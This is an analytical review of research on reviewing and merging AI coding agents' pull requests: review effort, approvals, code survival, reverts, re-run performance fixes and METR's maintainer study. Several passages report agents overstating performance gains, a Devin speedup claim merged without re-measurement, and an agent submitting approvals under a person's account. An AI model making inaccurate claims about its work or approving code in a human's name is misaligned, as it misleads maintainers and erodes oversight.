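Time to merge is an ambiguous measure of reviewer effort because it includes waiting. If a developer opens a pull request on Friday evening and a colleague merges it on Monday morning after reading it for five minutes, the time to merge is more than 60 hours. Later commits are also ambiguous, since the agent may have written them. Claude co-authored about a third of the revision commits that Watanabe and colleagues read.

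Similar comments can require very different amounts of reading. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments on agent PRs and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change, such as a function in a file that the agent had not touched. The comment would look the same whether the reviewer remembered the function or spent half an hour searching for it. Many reviews also leave no comments. Farrag cites earlier work in which the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether an agent or a person had written it.

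A small change can also take a long time to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience. It uses "reviewability debt" to mean the work left to a reviewer when a submitter has not explained the change, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it. Even a correct patch can leave the reviewer with a lot of this work, and the number of lines changed doesn't indicate how much.

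### Turnaround in the first AIDev release

Li and colleagues measured the time from opening to merge or closure in repositories with at least 500 stars. These are the medians, in hours:

| Author | Merged | Closed without merging |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Devin | 2.2 | 93.9 |
| Cursor | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Human | 3.9 | 27.6 |
| Claude Code | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 17.2 | 4.6 |

If these hours measured effort, a merged Copilot PR would require more than 50 times as much as a merged Codex one. Li and colleagues suggest that reviewers find Copilot's work harder to validate, and that Codex's is often either clearly correct or clearly flawed. They also warn that Codex's fast merges may reflect superficial review.

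Differences in how people use Codex and Copilot could explain much of the gap. Codex's users can read a change before opening a pull request, so the 0.3 hours may leave out most of their reading time. Copilot's 17.2 hours include the time it spends writing code, but that is a small part of the total, since it finished half its jobs within 13 minutes and three quarters within 19. A person then has to notice that Copilot has finished and approve the CI checks, which can add hours of waiting even though the work takes seconds. Devin's 93.9 hours for unmerged pull requests may also be partly waiting time, because Devin closes them after a period of inactivity.

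### Instant merges and abandoned pull requests

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 agent PRs from AIDev's repositories with more than 100 stars. Developers merged 28.3% of these PRs less than a minute after they were opened. Based on the counts for each agent, Codex wrote about 98% of these instant merges. The median instant merge changed 68 lines, which is too many to review carefully in under a minute, so either the developer had read the code before the PR was opened or nobody read it closely before the merge.

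Dao and colleagues report that 68.7% of the remaining pull requests were accepted, probably counting only those that were closed. In nearly the same data, Ehsani and colleagues found that people had merged 71.5% of all opened pull requests, and removing the instant merges lowers that figure to about 60%. By either measure, excluding merges that cannot have involved much review on GitHub lowers the merge rate noticeably.

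Dao and colleagues also counted how often agents "ghosted" reviewers, meaning that a person gave feedback, no new commit followed for more than 14 days, and the pull request was rejected. This happened in 3.8% of the 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, or about 90 cases. For Codex alone, the rate was 10% among its rejected pull requests with human feedback. Copilot's rate was 2.3% and Devin's was 0.9%.

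These rates give little support to the paper's conclusion that agents often fail when they have to revise their work. The definition also leaves out pull requests that are still open and those that a maintainer closed soon after commenting. When a Codex PR stalls, the developer who opened it may have lost interest and never passed the feedback to the agent.

Dao and colleagues mainly aimed to predict which pull requests would need the most review. They added up the reviews and comments on each one and trained a model to identify the top 20%. Using only information available when a pull request was opened, the model ranked one from the top 20% above one from the rest 96% of the time. On repositories outside its training data, the figure was 83%. Flagging the 20% of pull requests with the highest predictions would catch 69% of the actual top 20%. This could help maintainers decide what to look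 at first, but the model predicts the number of messages, including those from bots. Dao and colleagues report that leaving out bots changed whether a pull request counted as top 20% in only 1% of cases. That is surprising, because Duma and colleagues found that AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments in almost the same set of pull requests.

### Who reviews the work

Li and colleagues found no recorded review on 58.2% of agent PRs and 75.3% of human PRs. Agent PRs received more review by this measure, partly because bots took part twice as often (20.1% against 10.0%).

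Duma and colleagues found a smaller difference when they compared agent and human PRs within the same repositories, where 71.1% of agent PRs and 65.5% of human PRs had a review. In both groups, AI tools were the only reviewers for more than half of the reviewed PRs, and a person took part in about 30% of all PRs. People's comments differed more between the groups. About 26% of their comments on agent PRs were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human PRs. Most of the other comments counted as human review, but that category includes "thanks" and "done", so it doesn't show how much people evaluated the code.

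*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* has a larger and more recent sample, from 2,860 repositories with at least ten stars, up to February 2026. It reports no review comments on 50.2% of agent PRs and 37.9% of human ones. On average across projects, the PR's author was the only person in the discussion for 40.1% of merged agent PRs and 21.5% of merged human ones, while somebody else took part in 25.4% and 48.0%, respectively.

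This makes review of agents' work look much less independent, but the result depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who gave it the task can count as an independent reviewer, and the share of agent PRs with independent review rises from 25.4% to 65.5%, compared with 48.0% for human PRs.

The account that opens a pull request can determine whether a developer's check of an agent's work counts as outside review. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, separated agent pull requests opened by bot accounts from those opened under a person's account. Merged pull requests from bot accounts averaged more than three comments and three reviews, and fewer than 2% had no response from a person. Of the merged pull requests from people's accounts, 79% had no response from anyone except the author or a bot. A developer who checks Copilot's work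 and comments on it counts as an outside reviewer because Copilot uses a bot account. Codex opens pull requests under the developer's own account, so the same comment would count as the author's.

The table shows the percentage of pull requests that count as unreviewed under each definition.

| Source and pull requests | Counted as unreviewed if | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: all opened | nobody reviewed, including bots | 58 | 75 |
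| Duma and colleagues: shared repositories | nobody reviewed, including AI tools | 29 | 35 |
| Duma and colleagues: shared repositories | no person reviewed | 70 | 69 |
| *3100 Opinions*: merged | no person took part | 35 | 31 |
| *3100 Opinions*: merged | no person except the author took part | 75 | 52 |
| Gao and colleagues: merged, people's accounts | no other person responded | 79 | 20 |

In *3100 Opinions*, the share of merged agent PRs without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the human rate of 14%. The median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. But in a newer, much smaller sample, Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) found no human reviewer on 54.5% of 268 agent PRs merged in July and August 2026. Sampling error can't explain such a large difference, so the two sources probably count reviewers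 differently.

A few heavy users may account for much of the unreviewed work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. In those repositories, review rates for pull requests with traces of AI were typically about 8 percentage points lower than for other pull requests, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. The review rate for people who run fleets of agents was below 30%.

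Review by AI tools alone seems to go with a lower merge rate. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked at agent PRs that had review comments but no formal approval or request for changes. People merged 45.2% of all those with only AI comments, compared with 68.4% of those with only human comments. The researchers attribute this partly to unhelpful AI comments. In 60% of the unmerged PRs with only AI comments, fewer than a third of the comments raised a substantial problem. But they did not check the AI comments on merged PRs, which may have been just as unhelpful. Another possible explanation is that maintainers don't comment on work they have already decided against.

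### Review at a company that doubled its output

Private companies can have better records of who used AI and when. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company had labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-written.

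Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

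Over the same period, the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, apparently measured as a share of all opened pull requests. A forecaster who saw only the merge rate would have missed that reviews with comments had halved. If reviewers had examined each change as closely as before, the merge rate might have been lower, or the company might have merged far fewer pull requests.

He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge or closure and received about 9% more human comments. The number of review rounds was the same. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code in a study of 278,790 review conversations. Reviewers may have spent the extra time reading, or they may have put AI-written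 changes aside for longer. The company may also have labelled more complex work as AI-written.

Pull requests that still received written human comments took longer to merge after volume increased. Before the increase, one in ten took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through careful review.

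### Approvals without a known reviewer

At the fintech startup Bashi AI, even an approval did not mean that a person had reviewed the code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes 786 pull requests that the company's three engineers and their Claude Code agents merged between July and October 2026. Manji is the company's technical lead, so he had access to transcripts of his agents' sessions as well as the GitHub records.

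From 3 October, the company required approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges into the main branch, excluding those by a bot that updates dependencies, met this rule. But 71 of them (27%) had only approvals that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. He had made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which.

The number of approvals was also a poor guide to effort. In the last weeks of the study, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because somebody had changed the branch after they were given, often just to bring it up to date. Reviewers then had to approve again, which one engineer described as "close to zero effort" when the change was the same. The same engineer relied on agents to read the code line by line and draft reviews, but sometimes tested the results independently. One of these tests failed in three of five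 runs on the engineer's machine even though CI had passed.

Median time from opening to merge rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours after the company began enforcing approvals. Manji doesn't attribute this increase simply to extra review, because the company also changed its CI, merged pull requests one at a time and had a backlog. The case shows that an approval can reveal little about reviewer effort, but it can't show how common any of this is, because only two engineers answered questions about their work.

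### Subtracting review time

A simple calculation shows how much these missing minutes matter. Suppose each merged agent PR saves a developer a fixed amount of writing time, and each opened one takes some time to review, whether or not anyone merges it. Then:

net minutes saved per PR = merge rate × minutes saved per merge − review minutes per PR

If 70% of all opened pull requests are merged and each merge saves 60 minutes, the average pull request saves 42 minutes before review time is subtracted. At the same merge rate, the net saving is 40 minutes if review takes 2 minutes and 27 minutes if it takes 15. If review takes 45 minutes, there is a net loss of 3 minutes per pull request, and if it takes two hours, the loss is 78 minutes.

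An agent with a higher merge rate can be less useful if its work takes longer to review. If each merged pull request saves 60 minutes before counting review time, an agent with a 90% merge rate and 30 minutes of review per pull request saves a net 24 minutes per pull request, while one with a 60% merge rate and 5 minutes of review saves 31.

PRs written by people need review too, so a merged agent PR also saves the time somebody would have spent reviewing a colleague's version. If that review takes 10 minutes, each merge saves 70 minutes in total. In the example with 45 minutes of review, the loss of 3 minutes then becomes a gain of 4.

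GitHub data can supply the merge rate for this formula, but not the review minutes. Turnaround time can't replace them, because entering Copilot's 17.2 hours would imply a loss of more than 16 hours per pull request, nearly all of it probably waiting time. The 20% difference at the company is easier to use, but only if the time reviewers spend is assumed to grow in proportion to elapsed time. A 15-minute review would then take 18 minutes, and the net saving would fall from 27 minutes to 24.

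Time that developers spend before opening a pull request also counts. Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes reading each of 100 attempts, discards 25 and opens the other 75 as pull requests. GitHub doesn't record this reading time, which adds 6.7 minutes per pull request and reduces the net saving from 27 minutes to about 20.

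## What happens to the code after it is merged

The formula for net minutes saved counts every merge as a full saving. If a colleague later has to repair or remove the code, part of that saving is lost, and the merge rate overstates how much of the agent's work was usable. Researchers have checked merged code by tracking how long its lines last, tracing later bugs back to it, looking for reverts (commits that undo an earlier change), and running it again.

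### Survival and churn in the first three weeks

Popescu and colleagues sampled 1,560 commits from merged pull requests for each of five agents, and the same number for people. They usually took the first commit in a pull request, because it contains the agent's work before anyone reviewed it. They then compared it with later commits up to three days, one week and three weeks afterwards, using two main measures:

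survival rate = added lines that are still unchanged / all added lines

churn rate = lines since added or modified in the same files / all changed lines

After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact. The share was lower for every agent and remained lower after one week and three weeks. The differences were small, with Cliff's delta ranging from −0.05 to −0.14 (0 means the two groups don't differ, and −1 means every agent commit scores below every human one). Churn rates for human commits were mostly between 0 and 0.4 at all three intervals. The agents' medians were higher, and many of Claude Code's commits had rates between 0.8 and 1. Agents' churn rose only slightly between three days and three weeks, so most of the rewriting happened within days.

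Developers rewrite code not only when it is poor but also when the project is young. In a new project, each feature may change lines written the day before, even if those lines worked. Agents may work in new projects more often, since more of their pull requests are in repositories with no stars. Popescu and colleagues sampled commits from repositories at different levels of popularity to limit this problem, but stars are only a rough guide to a project's age.

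Requiring every line to survive also penalises large commits. If each line independently had a 1% chance of changing, a commit that added 60 lines (the median size of a human pull request) would stay intact 55% of the time, and one that added 376 lines (the median for Claude Code) only 2%. Developers tend to change neighbouring lines together, so the real effect is smaller, but it still makes agents look worse. Some of the rewriting may also have happened during review, because the three weeks start at the commit, not the merge.

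### Longer follow-up in the same repositories

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, compared agent and human code in the same 215 AIDev repositories. They tracked the source code added by 2,802 merged pull requests from each merge until the end of 2025, excluding third-party and generated files. By then, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones, with every pull request weighted equally. When every line was weighted equally instead, a few huge pull requests dominated the results and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

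This contradicts the finding that agents' code is less stable. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers tested how much such results depend on method, using 88 combinations of measurement choices. For a group of four agents, with most of the data from Copilot, the code almost never appeared to change sooner than human code. Devin's code appeared to change sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories when each line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 after the researchers allowed for the fact that one commit often changes many lines in a repository. Comparisons within repositories found no difference, but the data could only have revealed a difference of about threefold or more.

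Rahman and colleagues also used language models to classify why later commits had changed the code, and corrected the results for the models' errors. About one in four of these commits fixed a defect, whether the original code came from an agent or a person. Since most of the changes were not repairs, a survival rate doesn't directly measure the share of merged code that was good.

### Bugs and follow-up fixes

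Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for bugs in 2,275 merged agent PRs and 2,275 merged human ones from the same Python repositories and periods. They searched commit messages for words such as "fix", "crash" and "failure" to find bug fixes, then used SZZ, an algorithm that traces the lines changed by a fix back to the commit that introduced them. They divided each repository's period of agent use into four equal parts. In all four, a smaller share of agent PRs than human ones contained a commit that SZZ linked to a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last part, and even there it was negligible in size.

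Tracing bugs this way is unreliable. In an earlier test of the same software, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it flagged 67% of the commits that had. Errors on this scale can hide a large difference. Suppose 20% of human pull requests and 10% of agent ones introduced a bug. If the software were as accurate on the human pull requests as it was in that test, it would flag 34% of them. With the same rates of false alarms and missed bugs, it would flag 30% of the agent ones. The researchers also did not match pull requests by task, and agents did a lot of documentation and testing work, which is less likely to break a program.

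The share of agent PRs blamed for bugs fell between the second and third parts of the period. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents had improved or that developers had learned to check the agents' work. People probably also had less time to find bugs in the later PRs before data collection ended in November 2025.

Xia and Miller (2026) reached a less favourable result in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, which followed code in 182 active repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Overall, later commits changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as human ones, but bug fixes changed or removed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human ones. The 51% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 6% to 116%. It also depends on how researchers identify bug fixes, as Rahman and colleagues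 found when they repeated the analysis on their own data.

Xia and Miller also found that agents' code needed more maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance. Such projects may also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a merge is a weaker sign of quality when nobody has reviewed the code.

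*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) counted later pull requests (PRs) that fixed a problem in a merged one. The odds of needing such a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs as for human ones, and the same agent wrote about 70% of the fixes, according to Rahman and colleagues' summary. Within a repository, an agent PR with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of a follow-up fix.

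*Beyond Bug Fixes* checked the code of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. The researchers ran SonarQube, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns without running the program, on each repository before and after the merge. They found that 190 of the fixes (15.7%) introduced at least one new issue. Of the 1,190 new issues, 1,059 concerned maintainability, such as duplicated text or overly complex functions. Only 48 were potential bugs, so at most 4% of the fixes contained one. Nearly half of these potential bugs were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program. The study didn't compare agents with people, so it can't show whether agents introduce more of these issues.

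### Reverts

A revert is a clearer sign that a merge was a mistake, although developers also revert working code when plans change. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts in the 90 days after a merge and reported these rates:

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4 |
| Human | – | 11.5 |
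| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5 |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed significantly from people's. But the rates are rough, because Kraishan searched the history of the file each pull request had changed most for commit messages that mentioned a revert. Such a commit may have undone somebody else's change to that file, and the search misses code that developers replaced without calling it a revert. The human pull requests also came from 810 repositories, while at least 8,000 of Codex's came from other repositories. Codex's low rate may therefore partly reflect less active projects.

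Xia and Miller tracked individual lines of code and compared them within repositories. They estimated a 42% higher revert rate for agents' code, but the data were compatible with anything from 43% lower to about three and a half times as high. At the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that developers later reverted.

### Running the performance fixes again

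The most direct way to check a merge is to test whether the code does what its author claimed. Performance fixes suit this test because many come with a claimed gain that can be measured, and maintainers often accept the claim without checking it. In one case from *Merged, Not Measured*, Devin claimed to have cut the running time of a function in cal.com's scheduling software from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the pull request 1.1 hours after it was opened, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

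Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged performance fixes from their larger sample. Eighteen delivered the claimed gain, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests did not cover. Such a change isn't always harmful, but a performance fix normally shouldn't cause one. Only 12 fixes fell short, so at least 2 of the 18 that delivered the claimed gain must have changed behaviour, and between 4 and 16 delivered it without such a change.

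The researchers also tried to run 30 rejected fixes whose pull requests reported a measurement. They got 23 to run, and the claims held for 6 of them, so maintainers sometimes reject changes that work as described.

Both samples are small. If they were random, the share of fixes that produced real gains could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75% for merged fixes and from 13% to 46% for rejected ones. The samples also weren't representative. The merged fixes all changed a test, which only 37% of agents' performance fixes did, while the rejected ones all came with a measurement. The tests of rejected fixes used only three runs each, mostly on workloads that agents had built, so they may have missed some real gains.

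Qi and colleagues did not re-run human fixes, but they cite earlier research in which 16% of 98 JavaScript optimisations by people slowed the code on at least one engine tested. Their results apply only partly to SWE-bench Verified, because it doesn't grade speed.

### Why the two errors need not cancel

Bad merges make the merge rate too high as a measure of good code, and good rejections make it too low. Among closed pull requests:

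good share = merge rate × good share of merges + (1 − merge rate) × good share of rejections

Maintainers merged 57% of the closed performance fixes. If the re-run samples were representative, 60% of the merged fixes and 26% of the rejected ones performed as claimed. The share of all closed fixes that performed as claimed would then be 0.57 × 0.60 + 0.43 × 0.26 = 45%, which is 12 points below the merge rate. At a benchmark score of 70%, using this share instead of the merge rate lowers the discount factor from 0.81 to 0.65.

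A more lenient standard gives the opposite result. Suppose a merged change is good unless somebody reverts it, which makes about 92% of agents' merges good by Kraishan's figures. Suppose also that the 31% of rejections that Peralta and colleagues attributed to workflow all contained good code, and that the other rejections did not. With the 63% merge rate in their data, 69% of pull requests contain good code, and the discount factor rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

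The errors cancel only if the number of bad changes merged equals the number of good changes rejected. With the shares from the re-run performance fixes, that happens at a merge rate of 39%. At a merge rate of 90%, only 57% of all changes would be good, because there would be few rejections to offset the bad changes merged. In practice, the shares would change with the merge rate. A stricter maintainer merges fewer bad changes but probably rejects more good ones, so the merge rate can go from overstating an agent's ability to understating it even if the agent's code stays the same.

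## Maintainers' blind review of patches that pass benchmark tests

Asking people to review benchmark patches measures the conditional merge rate directly, because no user has discarded bad patches beforehand and nobody repairs patches before the decision. METR has done this twice. In 2025 its own researchers reviewed a few patches, and in March 2026 it recruited maintainers to review patches without telling them who had written each one.

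### A small trial in 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had resolved them in 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

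Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests, so the trial provides little evidence about the merge rate among passing patches. Even if maintainers would accept 60% of passing patches, they would refuse all four about one time in forty. The researchers also knew that an agent had written the code, and they did not review human patches for comparison.

All four passing patches lacked adequate tests, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took, so a refused patch can still save time. The two projects are stricter about tests and documentation than many others.

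### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For the 2026 study, METR recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR took attempts at those issues from Epoch AI's benchmark runs, covering five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had passed the tests on 30 issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, Claude Opus 4 on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63.

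The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. CI could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told them the patches had passed automated tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because the agents' instructions had not covered writing proper ones. For each patch, the maintainers accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. They saw different solutions to the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient between rounds.

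The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, apparently the 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. For its main results, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 golden patches, and this rate serves as the baseline.

On average, the models' acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below their benchmark scores. Dividing the acceptance rates by that baseline reduces the gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). The averages behind these gaps follow from two equations, where s is the benchmark score and a is the share of all attempts that maintainers accepted:

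s − a = 34.9

s − a / 0.68 = 24.2

The solution is s = 57.6 and a = 22.7. Maintainers therefore accepted 22.7 / 57.6 = 39% of the patches that passed, or 58% after normalising, which gives discount factors of 0.39 and 0.58. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment.

Maintainers rated many of the patches they refused as close to acceptable. Counting every patch rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable as a success reduces the gap before normalising from 34.9 points to 23.8 and raises the factor from 0.39 to 0.59.

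The maintainers' reasons for refusing patches differed by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly fix the issue. They accepted few additional patches from Claude Opus 4, although more of its failures were only in code quality, such as verbose code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 had much weaker code quality than the Anthropic models, even though it passed the tests almost as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two models with nearly the same benchmark score may therefore need their scores lowered by different amounts.

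The results also differ by project. The table shows the normalised gap between benchmark score and acceptance rate, and how fast the gap grew, with standard errors in brackets.

| Project | Maintainers | Gap (points) | Growth in gap (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 2 | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 1 | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 1 | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

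The gap for pytest is more than twice the one for scikit-learn. Since only one person reviewed the pytest patches, we can't tell whether the project is strict or the reviewer is. METR's standard errors reflect the number of patches but not how much the results might change with four other maintainers, so the uncertainty about the 24.2 points is larger than the standard error of 2.7.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style and convention problems. METR also lists as limitations the single benchmark, the single agent setup, the missing CI and the age of the issues.

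### What dividing by 68% assumes

METR's adjustment treats the 68% as a measure of how often maintainers accept good work. Suppose they accept good patches 68% of the time and bad ones with probability f. If a share g of the reviewed patches is good, the share they accept, m, is

m = 0.68g + f(1 − g)

and the share of good patches is therefore

g = (m − f) / (0.68 − f).

Dividing the acceptance rate by 68% to estimate the share of good patches assumes that maintainers never accept a bad one. If maintainers accept 34% of all patches, this gives an estimate of 50% good, but the estimate falls to 41% if they accept 10% of bad patches. For the 39% acceptance rate in METR's study, it falls from 58% to 51%.

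Maintainers approved a failing patch on only one issue in 27, which gives a rough estimate of 4% for f. At that value, the good share is 56%. But a faulty patch that passes the tests is probably harder to spot than one that fails them, so f could be higher for the patches in the main results. The re-run performance fixes show that maintainers sometimes merge code that doesn't work as claimed.

The adjustment also assumes that every golden patch was good and that maintainers would accept an equally good agent patch just as often. METR acknowledges that reviewers may have recognised some golden patches, since their projects had merged them. That would make the 68% too high and the agents' adjusted rate too low. Reviewers may also have been more suspicious of code they recognised as AI-written, which would also make the adjusted rate too low.

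The 58% estimate could instead be too high if some golden patches no longer meet the projects' standards. The maintainers rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. If only that 85% were good, and maintainers accepted none of the rest, they would accept good patches 0.68 / 0.85 = 80% of the time. Then 49% of the agents' passing patches would be good, instead of 58%. But a forecaster who only wants to compare agents' work with merged human work can still use the 58%, because the same standards apply to both.

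The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for golden patches could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the normalised factor from 0.73 down to 0.49. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

### Whether the gap is growing

METR also estimated that benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' normalised acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls this weak evidence that benchmark scores are improving faster than acceptance rates.

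Even if the gap did grow, the discount factor need not have changed. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of issues passed rose from 32% to 66% in about 15 months, or roughly 28 points a year. If the factor had stayed at 0.58 throughout, acceptance would have risen only 58% as fast, and the gap would have grown by 0.42 × 28, or about 12 points a year. That is slightly more than METR observed, so the study gives no reason to think the factor was falling.

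The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much stronger conclusion from the same data. It argued that acceptance rates had been flat since early 2025, so language models had not become better at programming for over a year. The post compared three descriptions of the data: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. It left out one language model at a time, fitted each description to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the missing one. The average squared errors were 0.0129 for the line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for no change, so the flat description predicted best.

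Five models are too few for this test to show that progress had stopped. The three errors hardly differ, corresponding to typical misses of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came before the supposed step. When the test leaves it out, the rising line must be extended back eight months from four models released in 2025, which can produce a large error even if models were improving. The result also conflicts with the post's own reading of the chart, because if the flat line were correct, there would have been no step in 2024 either.

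Readers on a discussion forum raised other objections to *Are LLMs not getting better?* One pointed out that METR had mixed flagship models with mid-range ones, which could hide a trend, and that the sample ended before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many users considered a clear improvement. Another thought most of the recent progress had come from the software that directs the models, which METR's study held fixed. Entropic Thoughts had acknowledged the claims about newer models but replied that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

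A third reader guessed that maintainers accept fewer than half of human pull requests on first review. If so, the 68% baseline is demanding, because golden patches are the final versions of human work, often revised after review, while the agents submitted first drafts.

### Correct patches that fail the tests

All of these estimates assume that patches that fail the tests are unacceptable. METR checked failing patches for 27 issues and found acceptable work on only one. However, METR did not choose those patches at random, and with so few issues, the true share of issues with acceptable failing patches could be as high as 19%.

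OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in about 16% of the benchmark's problems. If every fault caused the tests to reject a working patch, and 58% of these patches were good, the same share as among the passing ones, the share of attempts that are usable would rise by 0.16 × 58, or about 9 points. The ratio of usable attempts to benchmark score would rise from 0.58 to 0.74. This is a rough upper estimate, and the real effect is probably smaller, since agents passed some of the faulty problems anyway, sometimes because they had seen the solution in training.

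Tests can also accept incomplete fixes, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents working under human supervision confirmed faults in 200 of them, and a separate review by experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, found faults in 249. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of those 80 points, so at least 10 must come from broken ones. Some of these passes are probably incomplete fixes, since the engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

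Overly strict tests make the discount too large and overly weak tests make it too small, and benchmarks differ in their mix of the two. A discount measured on SWE-bench Verified may therefore be wrong for SWE-bench Pro, even with the same model and maintainers.

### FrontierCode

Another approach is to include maintainers' standards in the benchmark's grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the maker of Devin, built with more than 20 open-source developers. The developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed what a patch would need before they would merge it. Some of these criteria are blockers, and a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed one. Others, such as readability, only affect the score.

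The grading uses hidden tests to check whether the code works. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail if they detect the problem. It limits which files the patch may change and by how much. When a correct solution uses different names from the reference, a language model adapts the tests to the solution's names. Another language model judges code quality against the maintainers' written instructions. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

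In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so ordinary tests would pass. But a later change to the function would affect only the first line of the warning, and the maintainer had decided that this problem should block a merge.

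Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on unstated requirements, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the user has mentioned only one place. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports November scores of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Gemini, so the gap between those two may partly reflect how much computing each model used.

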